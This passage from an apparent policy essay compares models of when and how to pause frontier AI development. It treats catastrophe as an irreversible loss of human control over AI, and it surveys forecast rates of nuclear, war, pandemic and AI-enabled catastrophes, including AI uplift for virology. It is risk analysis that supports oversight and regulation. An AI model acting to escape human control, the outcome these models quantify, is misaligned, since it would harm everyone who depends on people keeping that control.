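| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Dangerous | Technology and spending | Wellbeing, with cumulative risk reported separately |
| Jones, 2023 | Safe | None | Wellbeing |
| Houlden | Safe | Time spent pausing | Wellbeing |
| Jones, 2025 | AI arrives regardless | Spending | Wellbeing |
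| Growiec and Prettner | Not building is an option | Safety research | Wellbeing |

The disagreement that matters most for timing, shown in the third column, is whether safety comes with time or with technology. If it comes with time, each year of delay makes the launch safer. If it comes with technology, slower progress means spending longer at each dangerous level with no gain in safety. Bostrom's "safety windfall" comes partly from technology.

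### From growth in general to AI alone

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results apply to a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects risk speeds up together. For example, vaccines arrive sooner along with engineered pathogens, and methods for controlling AI arrive sooner along with more capable AI. The results don't cover a policy of speeding up AI alone.

A counterexample in their paper shows the difference. Risk rises with technology, but protective policies and tools improve at a pace that doesn't depend on the rest of technology. Humanity has a chance of lasting survival if technology grows slowly enough for protection to get ahead of it, but that chance falls to zero if technology speeds up past a certain point.

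Suppose superintelligence is 20 years away at the normal pace, waiting carries a 0.1% risk each year, and the launch itself carries a 5% risk. Doubling the speed of AI progress would bring the launch forward by ten years and avoid about one percentage point of risk from waiting.

If safety depends only on the state of the technology, the launch is equally dangerous on either date, and hurrying is a clear gain. If safety instead improves by 10% with each calendar year, the risk at the earlier launch is about 13.6%, so hurrying adds nearly nine points of transition risk to avoid one point of risk from waiting. Hurrying breaks even when calendar time contributes about 1.7% a year. Speeding up AI therefore makes the world less safe if more than roughly a sixth of the 10% yearly progress depends on calendar time rather than on the technology.

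The share is probably larger than that. Access to better AI systems clearly helps with some safety problems, as Chen and colleagues' experiments with automated researchers suggest. But courts, regulators, international negotiators and people who have to check the research can't work ten times faster just because AI models improve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second channel has a similar lag. AI could make the world rich quickly, but governments would still have to go through elections and budgets before the wish to spend on safety protected anyone.

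They also find that if policymakers respond optimally, acceleration can be safer even when rushing makes each advance more dangerous. This result depends on safety measures that protect against many dangers at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new pathogens. It doesn't hold for safety equipment that every laboratory has to install separately. AI safety includes both kinds of work. A better alignment method could help with many systems, but developers have to test each new model separately, and faster development leaves them less time for each one.

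Slowing AI alone could make other dangers worse. The short forum post *safe stasis fallacy* gives the example of the movement against nuclear power, whose success led countries to burn more coal. A pause on AI might leave people with weaker tools against engineered pandemics. But the rest of the economy would keep growing during the pause, and so would the wealth and medical knowledge that make Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later stages safer. Their strongest argument against stagnation, that it leaves the world at a dangerous level forever, is therefore much weaker against a temporary pause on AI alone.

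## Can a limit on risk and a limit on delay both be kept?

In 2026 several people proposed terms for a temporary pause on AI. In August the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government cap the existential risk each leading AI company may create, for example at 1% a month. A month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risk could keep up.

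A government that slows its own companies will also worry about foreign rivals, so it will want to limit the delay. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both that the monthly hazard of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that no milestone in AI development will arrive more than a year late. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The answer depends on how much safety research reduces the hazard, and the regulator has to make both promises before it knows this.

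### Three uses for the same chips

The model covers a takeoff, a period of rapid progress that starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, which is close to superintelligence. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period.

A lab divides its computing power, or compute, among serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. Compute doubles every six months whatever the lab does. Better models also speed up capability research, so the same compute yields ten times as much of it at the end as at the start. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that protects every later model.

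The hazard per month is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the monthly state hazard from using a model of capability F, and k(F) is the step hazard of each unit of capability gained. Multiplying k(F) by speed, the capability gained per month, gives a monthly hazard. The last factor is the share of the danger that remains after safety research, and adding about 0.69 to S halves that share.

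In Binder's model, safety improves as time passes, but here the improvement depends partly on how the lab uses its compute. A lab that pauses and gives all its compute to customers still learns from the models it runs, at half the usual speed. A lab that puts all its compute into safety research uses 20 times the usual safety compute but learns only 2.74 times as fast, because extra compute has diminishing returns.

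### Where the 8.3% comes from

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Length of the takeoff at full speed | 18 months |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% |
| Chance of catastrophe under a safety regime | 40% |
| Permitted delay | 12 months |
| Ceiling on the hazard | 0.0492 a month |

The first four figures come from the AI Futures Project, which offers the two probabilities only as examples. Gan chose the ceiling so that a lab that slows down just enough to obey it uses exactly the permitted year of delay. Split among three leading companies, the ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each.

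To find out how productive safety research must be for these figures to fit together, Gan treats the safety regime as a 12-month pause at the very start, with the usual 5% of compute going to safety. A 75% chance of catastrophe is a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40% chance is 0.511. The pause itself adds only 0.018, because the first model is not very dangerous. A year of research therefore has to cut the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, or to 0.356 of its original size. If σ is the knowledge gained per month,

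e^(−12σ) = 0.356, so σ ≈ 0.0861,

and each month of research removes 1 − e^(−0.0861), or about 8.3%, of all later hazard.

This rate compounds to 64% a year, compared with about 10% in Binder's example, and nearly matches the 70% that Bostrom assumes only for a short burst after the dangerous system exists. The fit may also overstate the effect of research. The safety regime that the AI Futures Project describes would slow development mainly in the late stages and would push companies to withdraw misbehaving models and adopt safer designs. Some of the fall from 75% to 40% would come from those measures. If a year's pause cut the risk only to 55%, the same method would give a monthly rate of about 4.7%.

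### At least 17 months of learning

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, which means a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. This hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times to bring it down to the ceiling.

With all compute in safety research, knowledge grows by 0.0861 × 2.74 ≈ 0.236 a month, and one halving takes 0.693/0.236 ≈ 2.9 months. The minimum learning time is therefore

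5.8 halvings × 2.9 months ≈ 17 months.

The takeoff can last at most 30 months, which is 18 months at full speed plus the permitted delay of 12. At the fitted productivity, a lab that does only research learns enough in 17.2 months, which is within the deadline. If research is half as productive, the learning takes about 34 months and the lab misses the deadline. No plan can meet both limits if productivity is below 17.2/30, or about 0.57, of the fitted value, because pausing, slowing down or reordering the work cannot produce knowledge faster than doing only research.

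Meeting this threshold does not guarantee success, since the calculation leaves no compute for building the more capable models. It also ignores step hazard.

At 0.57 of the fitted value, a month of research at the usual share removes about 4.8% of later hazard. Binder's rate is far lower. If safety research progressed at 10% a year and the models were as dangerous as Gan assumes, the minimum learning time would be about 15 years. Research should go faster during a takeoff because AI would do much of it, but nobody knows whether it would go several times faster.

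The threshold also depends on the two limits. Halving the limit on risk means the hazard must halve once more, and it raises the threshold to 0.67. Cutting the limit on delay to six months raises the threshold to 0.72.

### Learning first, then repeating the path

Under Gan's proposed policy, a lab spends the first year using all its compute for safety research, and its capability does not advance. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, exactly a year late.

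This is feasible because the lab's compute grows. After a year the lab has four times as much, so an eighth of its compute supports the same capability research that half did a year earlier. In the strictest version, the other seven-eighths go to safety research until the takeoff ends.

This version meets both limits if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fit implies. At 0.69, the first year adds 1.96 to S and the next 18 months add 2.78, for a total of 4.74, which is just enough to bring the final hazard down to the ceiling. This total is higher than the 4.05 used for the 17-month minimum because the lab is also advancing, and at full pace the step hazard doubles the danger. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can neither find a policy that meets both limits nor rule one out.

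At 0.69 the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and at the fitted productivity it leaves 2%. Customers would get no AI services for the first 30 months and would lose 13% of the value of those services over five years. The percentage is small because most of the value comes late, when models are better and compute is plentiful.

A company with no customers for two and a half years probably could not keep doubling its compute every six months. If compute stayed constant during the learning year and then started growing again, capability research would need half of the compute instead of an eighth, and the required productivity would rise from 0.69 to about 0.78.

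A regulator who knew that research was at least as productive as the fitted estimate could choose a plan with only 7.5 months of learning. Customers would then get 39% of compute while development resumes, and the five-year loss would fall to 4.1%. Customers would still lose about half of the value of the first two years, and the chance of catastrophe would again be 8%, because the plan uses the whole margin under the ceiling.

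This assumes that what researchers learn from early models still applies to later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless by the end of the takeoff, the strictest version would need 1.07 times the fitted productivity. The policy therefore depends on how fast researchers learn and how long their findings remain useful, both of which are unknown.

### Early and late pauses

Bostrom's two-phase models favour waiting until better systems exist before pausing. Gan's scenario mostly favours pausing at the start. In the simplest case, where a pause shifts the rest of the path without changing it, a short pause reduces cumulative hazard, per month, by

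m × A − w,

where m is the knowledge gained in a month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead and w is the monthly hazard of the model that stays in use. This is Binder's comparison again, with the danger of the current AI system in place of a constant background hazard. At the start, with the usual safety share, a month saves 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024 ≈ 0.117.

The saving shrinks as development proceeds and disappears around month 16. By then less danger lies ahead, and the model in use poses a hazard of roughly 8% a month even if nobody trains a stronger one.

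A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed research compute going to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Pausing immediately remains best even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff. If half of the early knowledge is also lost along the way, the best time to start the pause moves to month 9, but waiting until then only lowers the risk from 30% to 27%.

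Gan and Bostrom disagree mostly because of two differences in their assumptions. In the schedule worked through earlier, Bostrom assumes safety research speeds up more than twentyfold for a few months once the system exists, while Gan tries only a threefold increase. Bostrom also treats the finished system as harmless until its release, except in the case with higher death rates, whereas in Gan's model pausing with a powerful system is itself dangerous. If developers could safely contain the system while studying it, w would be close to zero and a pause would remain worthwhile almost to the end. Whether they can is probably the most important question for anyone choosing between an early pause and a late one.

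A ceiling on the hazard further restricts when a pause can begin. At full speed the hazard passes the ceiling of 0.0492 a month in month 13, so a pause that begins later cannot prevent the breach.

A pause can also lower the risk even if safety research achieves nothing. A year's pause at the start still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 points, because the lab resumes with more compute and passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk instead. Even the early benefit depends on the assumption that rushing doesn't make each advance more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner examined the possibility that it does, so this benefit is a poor reason to pause.

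### A ceiling can leave most of the danger

A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The ceiling therefore guarantees very little by itself. Learning first does much better because its hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the takeoff.

A lab that did only what the ceiling required would run at full speed for 13 months and then spend the rest of the takeoff at the limit. Gan compares this with other rules, adjusting each to cause a year's delay except the last, which causes none. The table gives the chance of catastrophe under each rule, compared with 75% at full speed throughout.

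| Rule | Main scenario | Research half as productive | Research three times as productive by the end | Danger continues after the takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety | 16% | 40% | 12% | 11% |
| Pause, with freed compute going to safety | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Pause, with all compute going to customers | 63% | 67% | 62% | 63% |
| Ceiling on hazard | 65% | 96% | 10% | 23% |
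| Only older models may do AI research | 68% | 81% | 56% | 45% |
| More safety research, at customers' expense | 46% | 60% | 39% | 42% |

The AI Futures Project prefers a risk cap to fixed compute shares because fixed shares add most of the extra time early, when models are weak. It considers time near the end more valuable because smarter AI can help with alignment. This preference looks badly wrong in Gan's main scenario, but it looks right when research becomes three times as productive, because the risk cap is then the best of the six rules.

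The ceiling is also the most erratic rule. When research is weak, the lab spends its extra year at high capability, where every month is dangerous and brings little new protection. Minimum compute shares seem safer for a regulator who doesn't know how productive research will be, because they reduce the risk in all ten versions of the model that Gan tries, by 15 to 71 points.

### Danger afterwards, and lower starting risks

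Gan's main scenario stops counting hazard when the takeoff ends, on the view that an AI still under control by then could help align its successors. A great deal rests on this. Under the strictest learn-first policy, with productivity at 0.69, the final model still has a state hazard of about 0.025 a month. If that danger continued and the lab went back to its usual 5% safety share, it would add about 0.41 to the cumulative hazard, and the total chance of catastrophe would be about 39% instead of 8%. (Full speed would then end in catastrophe almost certainly.)

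Gan's own test scales the hazards down so that developing at full speed still carries a 75% risk when the later danger is included. The last column of the table shows the results. Rules that place the delay late in development improve the most, because knowledge gained near the end now also protects the years that follow.

Many people would put the full-speed risk well below 75%, so Gan reruns the scenario at 25%, 10% and 5%. The two thresholds stay at 0.57 and 0.69 because Gan tightens the ceiling in proportion, to 0.0037 a month in the 10% case, which keeps the final model 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. The reruns therefore don't show that the original ceiling is equally hard to meet at every level of risk.

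If the ceiling stayed at 0.0492 while the full-speed risk fell to 10%, the final hazard would be only 4.4 times too high. About six months of learning could correct that, and the lower threshold would drop to roughly 0.21. A cap near the AI Futures Project's example should therefore be fairly easy to meet for someone who thinks the risk is 10%. The limits on risk and delay conflict mainly for people who think AI is very dangerous or want a much stricter cap.

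A slower takeoff makes the deadline easier to meet but increases the value lost. If reaching full speed takes 36 months instead of 18, the thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.59. Customers under the strictest policy then wait four years and lose 43% of five-year value.

### A speed limit when the danger itself is unknown

Gan's regulator knows how dangerous each model would be without safety work and is unsure only about the research. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator who doesn't know whether the technology is harmful.

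In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot reverse the decision. People learn about the dangers by using the technology at larger scale and by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear. The company may know more than the regulator. It also takes more risk than society would like, because it keeps much of the gain and bears only part of the harm.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and revises the cap as public evidence arrives. Below the cap, the company can do as it likes and pays no tax.

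To see why this works, suppose a new system brings society a gain of 1 if it is safe and a loss of 2 if it is harmful. Society should deploy it only if the chance of harm is below one in three. The company gets the same gain but bears only a quarter of the loss, so it would deploy at any chance of harm below two in three. While the chance of harm is 50% on public evidence, the regulator keeps the cap at zero.

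Later evidence lowers the chance to 25%, and the regulator raises the cap. If the company's private tests now put the chance at 80%, the company holds back, which is also better for society. If they put it at 50%, the company goes ahead even though waiting would be better for society, but a regulator who couldn't see those tests would have gone ahead too. So the company's extra information can improve on what the regulator would have achieved alone, but can't make the outcome worse.

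Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this holds over many periods, when slowing down also keeps open the option of stopping later. No other rule gives a better worst-case result across all the ways the company might learn and all the risk-loving preferences the model allows. They also show that, with a finite number of technology levels, it is the only rule that both has this guarantee and never gives a regulator reason to replace it partway through. This matters for AI because companies might expect a government to give way once a promising system exists.

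Even the best guarantee can be weak. In the example, the regulator would keep the system switched off if the evidence never improved. The theorem also doesn't give a figure for the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave its level, and who should set it, to democratic debate. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight.

Their main results concern learning about danger, whereas safety research in Gan's model reduces it. They extend their own model by letting a harmful technology become safe at some rate over time, but they assume that making it safe never gets easier as the technology scales up, which rules out Bostrom's safety windfall.

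Gan's policy would benefit from the adaptive part of their approach. It commits the lab to a fixed plan at the start, although the lab would presumably learn something about how productive safety research is from a year of doing it full-time. A regulator who could revise the plan might end the learning phase early if results were good, or tighten the limits on development if they were poor.

### Rivals, cheating and ordinary deaths

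Neither model includes a rival that reacts. Gan represents the rival as a fixed limit of 12 months on delay, and Koh and Sanguanmoo model a single company. Two companion papers use the same takeoff model to fill this gap. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) covers a race among labs, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) covers agreements between countries to pause.

Both models also assume that the company obeys. A limit on risk requires someone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and the AI Futures Project expects companies to press the assessors for low estimates. It also doubts that regulators can reliably tell safety research from capability research, so it suggests requiring companies to publish their safety research, which would leave them little reason to disguise other projects as safety research.

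Capability research disguised as safety research could do serious damage. In one of Gan's variants, a fifth of the compute labelled as safety research also advances capability. The ceiling then raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 99%, but minimum compute shares work as well as before.

The model also leaves out dangers from outside AI, including the ordinary deaths that drive Bostrom's results. Adding them would change little in the main scenario. A year's delay would see 2.5% of the population die at Bostrom's death rate, or about 0.8% at the world's actual rate, while learning first lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 67 percentage points. If the risk at full speed were 5%, the same policy would lower it by less than five points. A planner who counts only people now alive would still gain from the delay, but much less, and lower productivity or lost knowledge could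 eliminate the gain.

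## How high is the yearly risk while waiting?

Gan leaves out dangers from outside AI, and Binder's interim hazard of 0.1% a year was only an illustration. Other people's estimates of these dangers run from nearly 5% a year to less than one in a hundred billion. Much of that range exists because people counted different events.

Extinction differs from a large catastrophe, which might kill a million people, or even a billion, but leave survivors who rebuild. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture given in May, expresses this difference in an equation that multiplies each year's wellbeing by a survival term, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 forever after extinction. A catastrophe lowers wellbeing for some years, but the survival term stays at 1.

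An event can also matter for timing without killing many people. A war might end US-Chinese cooperation on AI safety, so that whoever launches superintelligence afterwards takes less care. Binder's δ counts only extinction, so a planner can't simply put the yearly chance of a war into the formula.

### Nuclear war

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear specialists. In it, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate forecasting record, estimated how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. Spread over about 20 years, these are yearly risks of 0.26% and 0.05% respectively.

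In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, participants estimated the chances of worse outcomes, including extinction and a nuclear war that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The table shows all the answers as yearly rates.

| Nuclear event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
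| At least 10 million deaths (2024 survey) | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| At least a tenth of humanity killed (2022) | 0.11% | 0.05% |
| Extinction (2022) | 0.007% | 0.001% |

The largest drop in probability is the last one, from the loss of a tenth of humanity to extinction. The experts think extinction is about 15 times less likely than the loss of a tenth of humanity, and the superforecasters think it is about 50 times less likely. At the top of the scale, the research group Rethink Priorities put the chance of any nuclear war at 1.1% a year in an older estimate, about 150 times the experts' rate for extinction.

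These rates are rough. The superforecasters' first two figures are equal, although the second event kills about 80 times as many people. This would mean that practically every war that kills 10 million people goes on to kill 800 million. The two figures come from different groups of superforecasters, who answered two years apart, but the mismatch suggests that such forecasts can easily be several times too high or too low. The experts' 2022 figure for the death of a tenth of humanity also comes from only 12 specialists.

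Track records don't show which group to believe. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts with results on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds that experts and superforecasters did about equally well, though none of the questions could test a forecast about 2100.

The hazard also depends on what governments do. The median expert in the 2024 survey gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe and fighting between Russia and NATO would triple it. The median expert also thought six policies, including a secure network for leaders to communicate in a crisis, would together halve the risk. A planner who intends to wait for decades could therefore lower δ as well as p(t), though the experts gave the crisis network only a 15% chance of being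 set up.

One commenter on the EA Forum puts the risk of extinction from nuclear war far lower, at about 6 in a trillion a year. The commenter argues that the area nuclear arsenals could destroy has shrunk and that richer societies could cope better with a nuclear winter. Both points support a low figure, but not one this low, because even a one-in-a-million chance that the reasoning is badly wrong would account for most of the risk.

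### War between great powers

Great powers have fought about two wars a century over the last few centuries, which suggests a risk of roughly 2% a year. At that rate, the chance of no such war in the 77 years after 1945 would have been 0.98^77, or 21%. The long peace is therefore some evidence that the risk has fallen, but it could also be luck.

A forum analysis weighs these two explanations and estimates a 45% chance of a great-power war by 2100, a 10% chance of one at least as bad as the Second World War, and a 1% chance of one that causes extinction. These correspond to yearly rates of about 0.8%, 0.14% and 0.013%. The sizes of past wars show no clear upper limit, so the extinction estimate depends on judgement about whether a war could reach people in isolated places.

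The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) is more pessimistic about the near future. Its members gave a 12% chance, or about 1.3% a year, that a world war would kill more than a million people in a single year during the next decade. They gave a 23% chance, or 2.6% a year, that wars of any kind would kill that many in a year. These risks overlap heavily with nuclear war, so adding them to the rates in the previous table would count much of the same risk twice.

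In a more recent survey, *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026), more than 40% of 447 geopolitical experts expected another world war within ten years, and 22% expected someone to use a nuclear weapon. These are shares of respondents, not probabilities, so the survey shows widespread worry but doesn't give a yearly rate. For example, if all 447 had put the chance of a world war at 45%, presumably none would have said they expected one.

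### Engineered pandemics

The best-documented estimates of biological risk concern epidemics that fall far short of extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028. This includes accidental laboratory leaks as well as attacks.

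The experts' median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most thought this would not happen until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. Taken literally, their answers imply that the risk was five times their baseline estimate almost as soon as they had given it.

A later experiment points the other way. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with access to AI models and the internet, 5.2% completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked forecasters to predict these results, and the median guess for the AI group was 27%. After the forecasters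 learned the results, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The two studies are compatible, because someone can know how to fix an experiment without having the manual skill to run it. But the trial used models from the summer of 2025, and current ones are much more capable, so it is weak evidence that AI gives novices little help now. The forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold advantage for the AI group.

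*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases, expert opinion and comparisons with similar events to estimate a 0.15% yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. The chance rises to 1.0% if AI enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The paper equates this increase with 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies that the average epidemic in its model kills about 1.4 million people, or fewer than one in 5,000 people worldwide.

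Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, or about 0.01% a year. They gave extinction from any biological cause about a 0.01% chance over the whole period. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* notes that both superforecasters and experts thought biological risks were less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause either outcome. The tournament took place before most of the evidence about AI and virology appeared, so these figures may be too low for the coming decades.

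Safeguards could offset much of the increase. The experts in the first study put the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. With protections against misuse of the models and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders, their estimate dropped to 0.4%.

### AI-assisted attacks

The highest rates in the literature are for attacks that use AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 over three rounds, letting them see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. On average, the experts gave a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause catastrophic harm within five years, or 12% if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risk. These chances correspond to rates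 of 4.7% and 2.6% a year.

A harm counts as "catastrophic" here if it causes more than a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or the breakdown of democratic norms on a global scale. Jones values a life at $10 million, so a million deaths would be equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not match and that different experts may have had different harms in mind. The 4.7% is therefore mostly a forecast of serious damage and gives very little information about extinction.

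The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts of both small and large events by the same panel, made in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, which is about 3.9% a year. The median chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 (about 0.03% a year) and 10% if it progresses rapidly (about 0.14% a year).

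The slow case gives a planner a better estimate of the risk while waiting. In the rapid case, AI in 2030 matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work, so much of the 10% is presumably transition risk. In the slow case, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, but even the 2% may include some transition risk because superintelligence could still arrive later in the century.

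### What incidents can and cannot show

Misuse of AI is already common enough to be counted. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compiles incidents and hazards recorded by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, up to August 2026. It also cites an April warning from an international group of experts that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. Money lost to crime is easier to measure. Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid.

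The worst attacks are still rare, so a short period without one is weak evidence about their rate. Forecasters for the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave a 4% chance that a state would use AI to seriously disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country by July 2026. No such attack happened, but that outcome was 96% likely if their figure was right and 99% likely if the true chance was 1%, so it hardly helps to choose between the two figures.

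We also can't get an extinction rate by extending a chart of incidents. Media reports of incidents increase when more people use AI and when journalists pay more attention, even if each use is as safe as before. More importantly, frequent small harms and extinction have different causes. Fraud can double every few years without making a pathogen any more likely to reach every island and research station. To get an extinction rate, we would also need to estimate at least the chance that an attack becomes a global catastrophe and the chance that such a catastrophe leaves no survivors. The incident data contain no examples of either event.

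Incidents still help estimate the early steps. If attackers with little training begin to succeed at tasks that used to require experts, a large attack has become more likely, and so has any outcome that depends on one. Incidents can also reduce the later hazard by prompting governments to act. Some forecasters on the institute's panel expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity.

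If the hazard does rise as AI spreads, a constant δ will give the wrong launch date even if it is correct today.

### Ord's century figures as yearly rates

Ord's 2020 estimates in *The Precipice* remain the usual starting point for δ, and the Treasury lecture still quoted his total of 1 in 6 in 2026. They are chances of existential catastrophe, not only of extinction, over a century. If P is the chance for the century, a constant yearly rate is

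δ = −ln(1 − P)/100.

For engineered pandemics, P is 1 in 30, so δ = −ln(0.967)/100 ≈ 0.034%.

| Source of risk | Ord's chance for the century | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |
| Other man-made risks | 1 in 50 | 0.020% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 0.105% |
| All risks, including smaller ones not shown | 1 in 6 | 0.18% |

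The total of 0.18% is too high to use as the yearly risk while waiting, because it includes the risk from AI itself. Using it in Binder's formula would count the risk of the launch twice. Excluding AI leaves 0.09% a year, which is close to Binder's figure.

That agreement is less reassuring than it looks. About three-fifths of the 0.09% comes from "unforeseen" and "other" risks, for which there are few forecasts to compare. Most of the rest comes from engineered pandemics, where Ord's estimate is more than a hundred times the superforecasters' rate for biological extinction. His estimate may be higher partly because it includes collapses that leave survivors but no recovery, though these would have to be far more likely than extinction to explain the gap. Ord and the superforecasters do agree on nuclear war, at about 0.001% a year.

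If the superforecasters are right, the extinction risk from nuclear war and pandemics together is little more than 0.001% a year. Binder's figure would then be nearly a hundred times too high for those two dangers, but it could still be roughly right overall if unforeseen risks are as large as Ord thinks.

The planner in Bostrom's models can mostly ignore this disagreement. In the institute's slow case, the panel's answers imply a roughly 7% chance that some catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, or about 0.09% a year. If each such event killed exactly a tenth of the population, this risk would add 0.009 percentage points to a person's yearly risk of death, which is already about 0.8% from ordinary causes. Even if each event killed everyone, the increase would be about a ninth of the ordinary rate.

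### Shocks that make the launch more dangerous

For a planner who mainly wants humanity to survive, the biggest cost of waiting may come from events that kill relatively few people. Suppose that a shock has a yearly chance s of happening, and that it would raise the transition risk by Δ. Each year of waiting then lowers the expected chance of success by s × Δ. To compare this with Binder's δ, divide it by the chance of success:

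added hazard = s × Δ/(1 − p).

A 1% yearly chance of a shock that raises the transition risk from 20% to 30% adds a hazard of 0.01 × 0.10/0.80, or 0.125% a year. This is larger than Binder's entire interim hazard, even if the shock kills no one.

The 1% comes from a LessWrong exchange about how much existential risk is worth accepting to have AGI a year earlier. One participant proposed 0.1%. A critic called this very aggressive, doubted that any government would knowingly accept that much risk of extinction for a one-year speedup, and guessed that society would endorse closer to 0.01%.

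They were answering different questions. The proposer imagined a world where at least the United States was already taking strong action against misalignment, even though this meant many years of delay. Each further year would carry roughly a 1% chance that some outside shock would end this careful period and leave AI to be built under worse governance. The critic was considering only the benefits that would arrive a year late. On that narrower question, the proposer's answer was 0.002%, a fifth of what the critic thought society would accept.

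| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1% a year | Chance of a shock that could leave AI under worse governance |
| 0.1% | Risk worth accepting to avoid a year's delay, counting such shocks |
| 0.01% | The critic's guess at what society would accept for a year's earlier benefits |
| 0.002% | The proposer's own answer to the same question |

Only the first figure is a hazard rate. The others are how much transition risk a person would accept to avoid a year's delay, which depends on what the person values as well as on what might happen. The 0.1% is consistent with the 1% if a typical shock would raise the transition risk by about ten percentage points, but the proposer said only that there was a substantial chance of the risk increasing greatly.

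If superintelligence would end ordinary deaths, and extinction were no worse than the deaths of everyone alive, society should accept an extinction risk of up to about 0.8%, the yearly death rate, to get superintelligence a year earlier. A society that accepts only the critic's 0.01% must either think extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone alive or doubt that superintelligence would prevent that many deaths.

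The proposer was not sure that governments are so careful, since they seem to tolerate large risks from nuclear weapons that they could reduce with some sacrifice. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes an account of the Cuban missile crisis that supports this doubt. In that account, the hawks favoured whatever was most likely to force the missiles out, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves wanted above all to keep the risk of nuclear catastrophe low. The proposer also suspected status quo bias. People might refuse to speed AI up if doing so added 0.1% of risk, yet also refuse to delay it by a year to remove 0.1%.

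A 1% yearly chance of a serious shock seems reasonable, and perhaps low. Estimates for a great-power war alone are around 1% a year. The nuclear experts gave a 25% chance of an invasion of Taiwan by 2030, or about 5% a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

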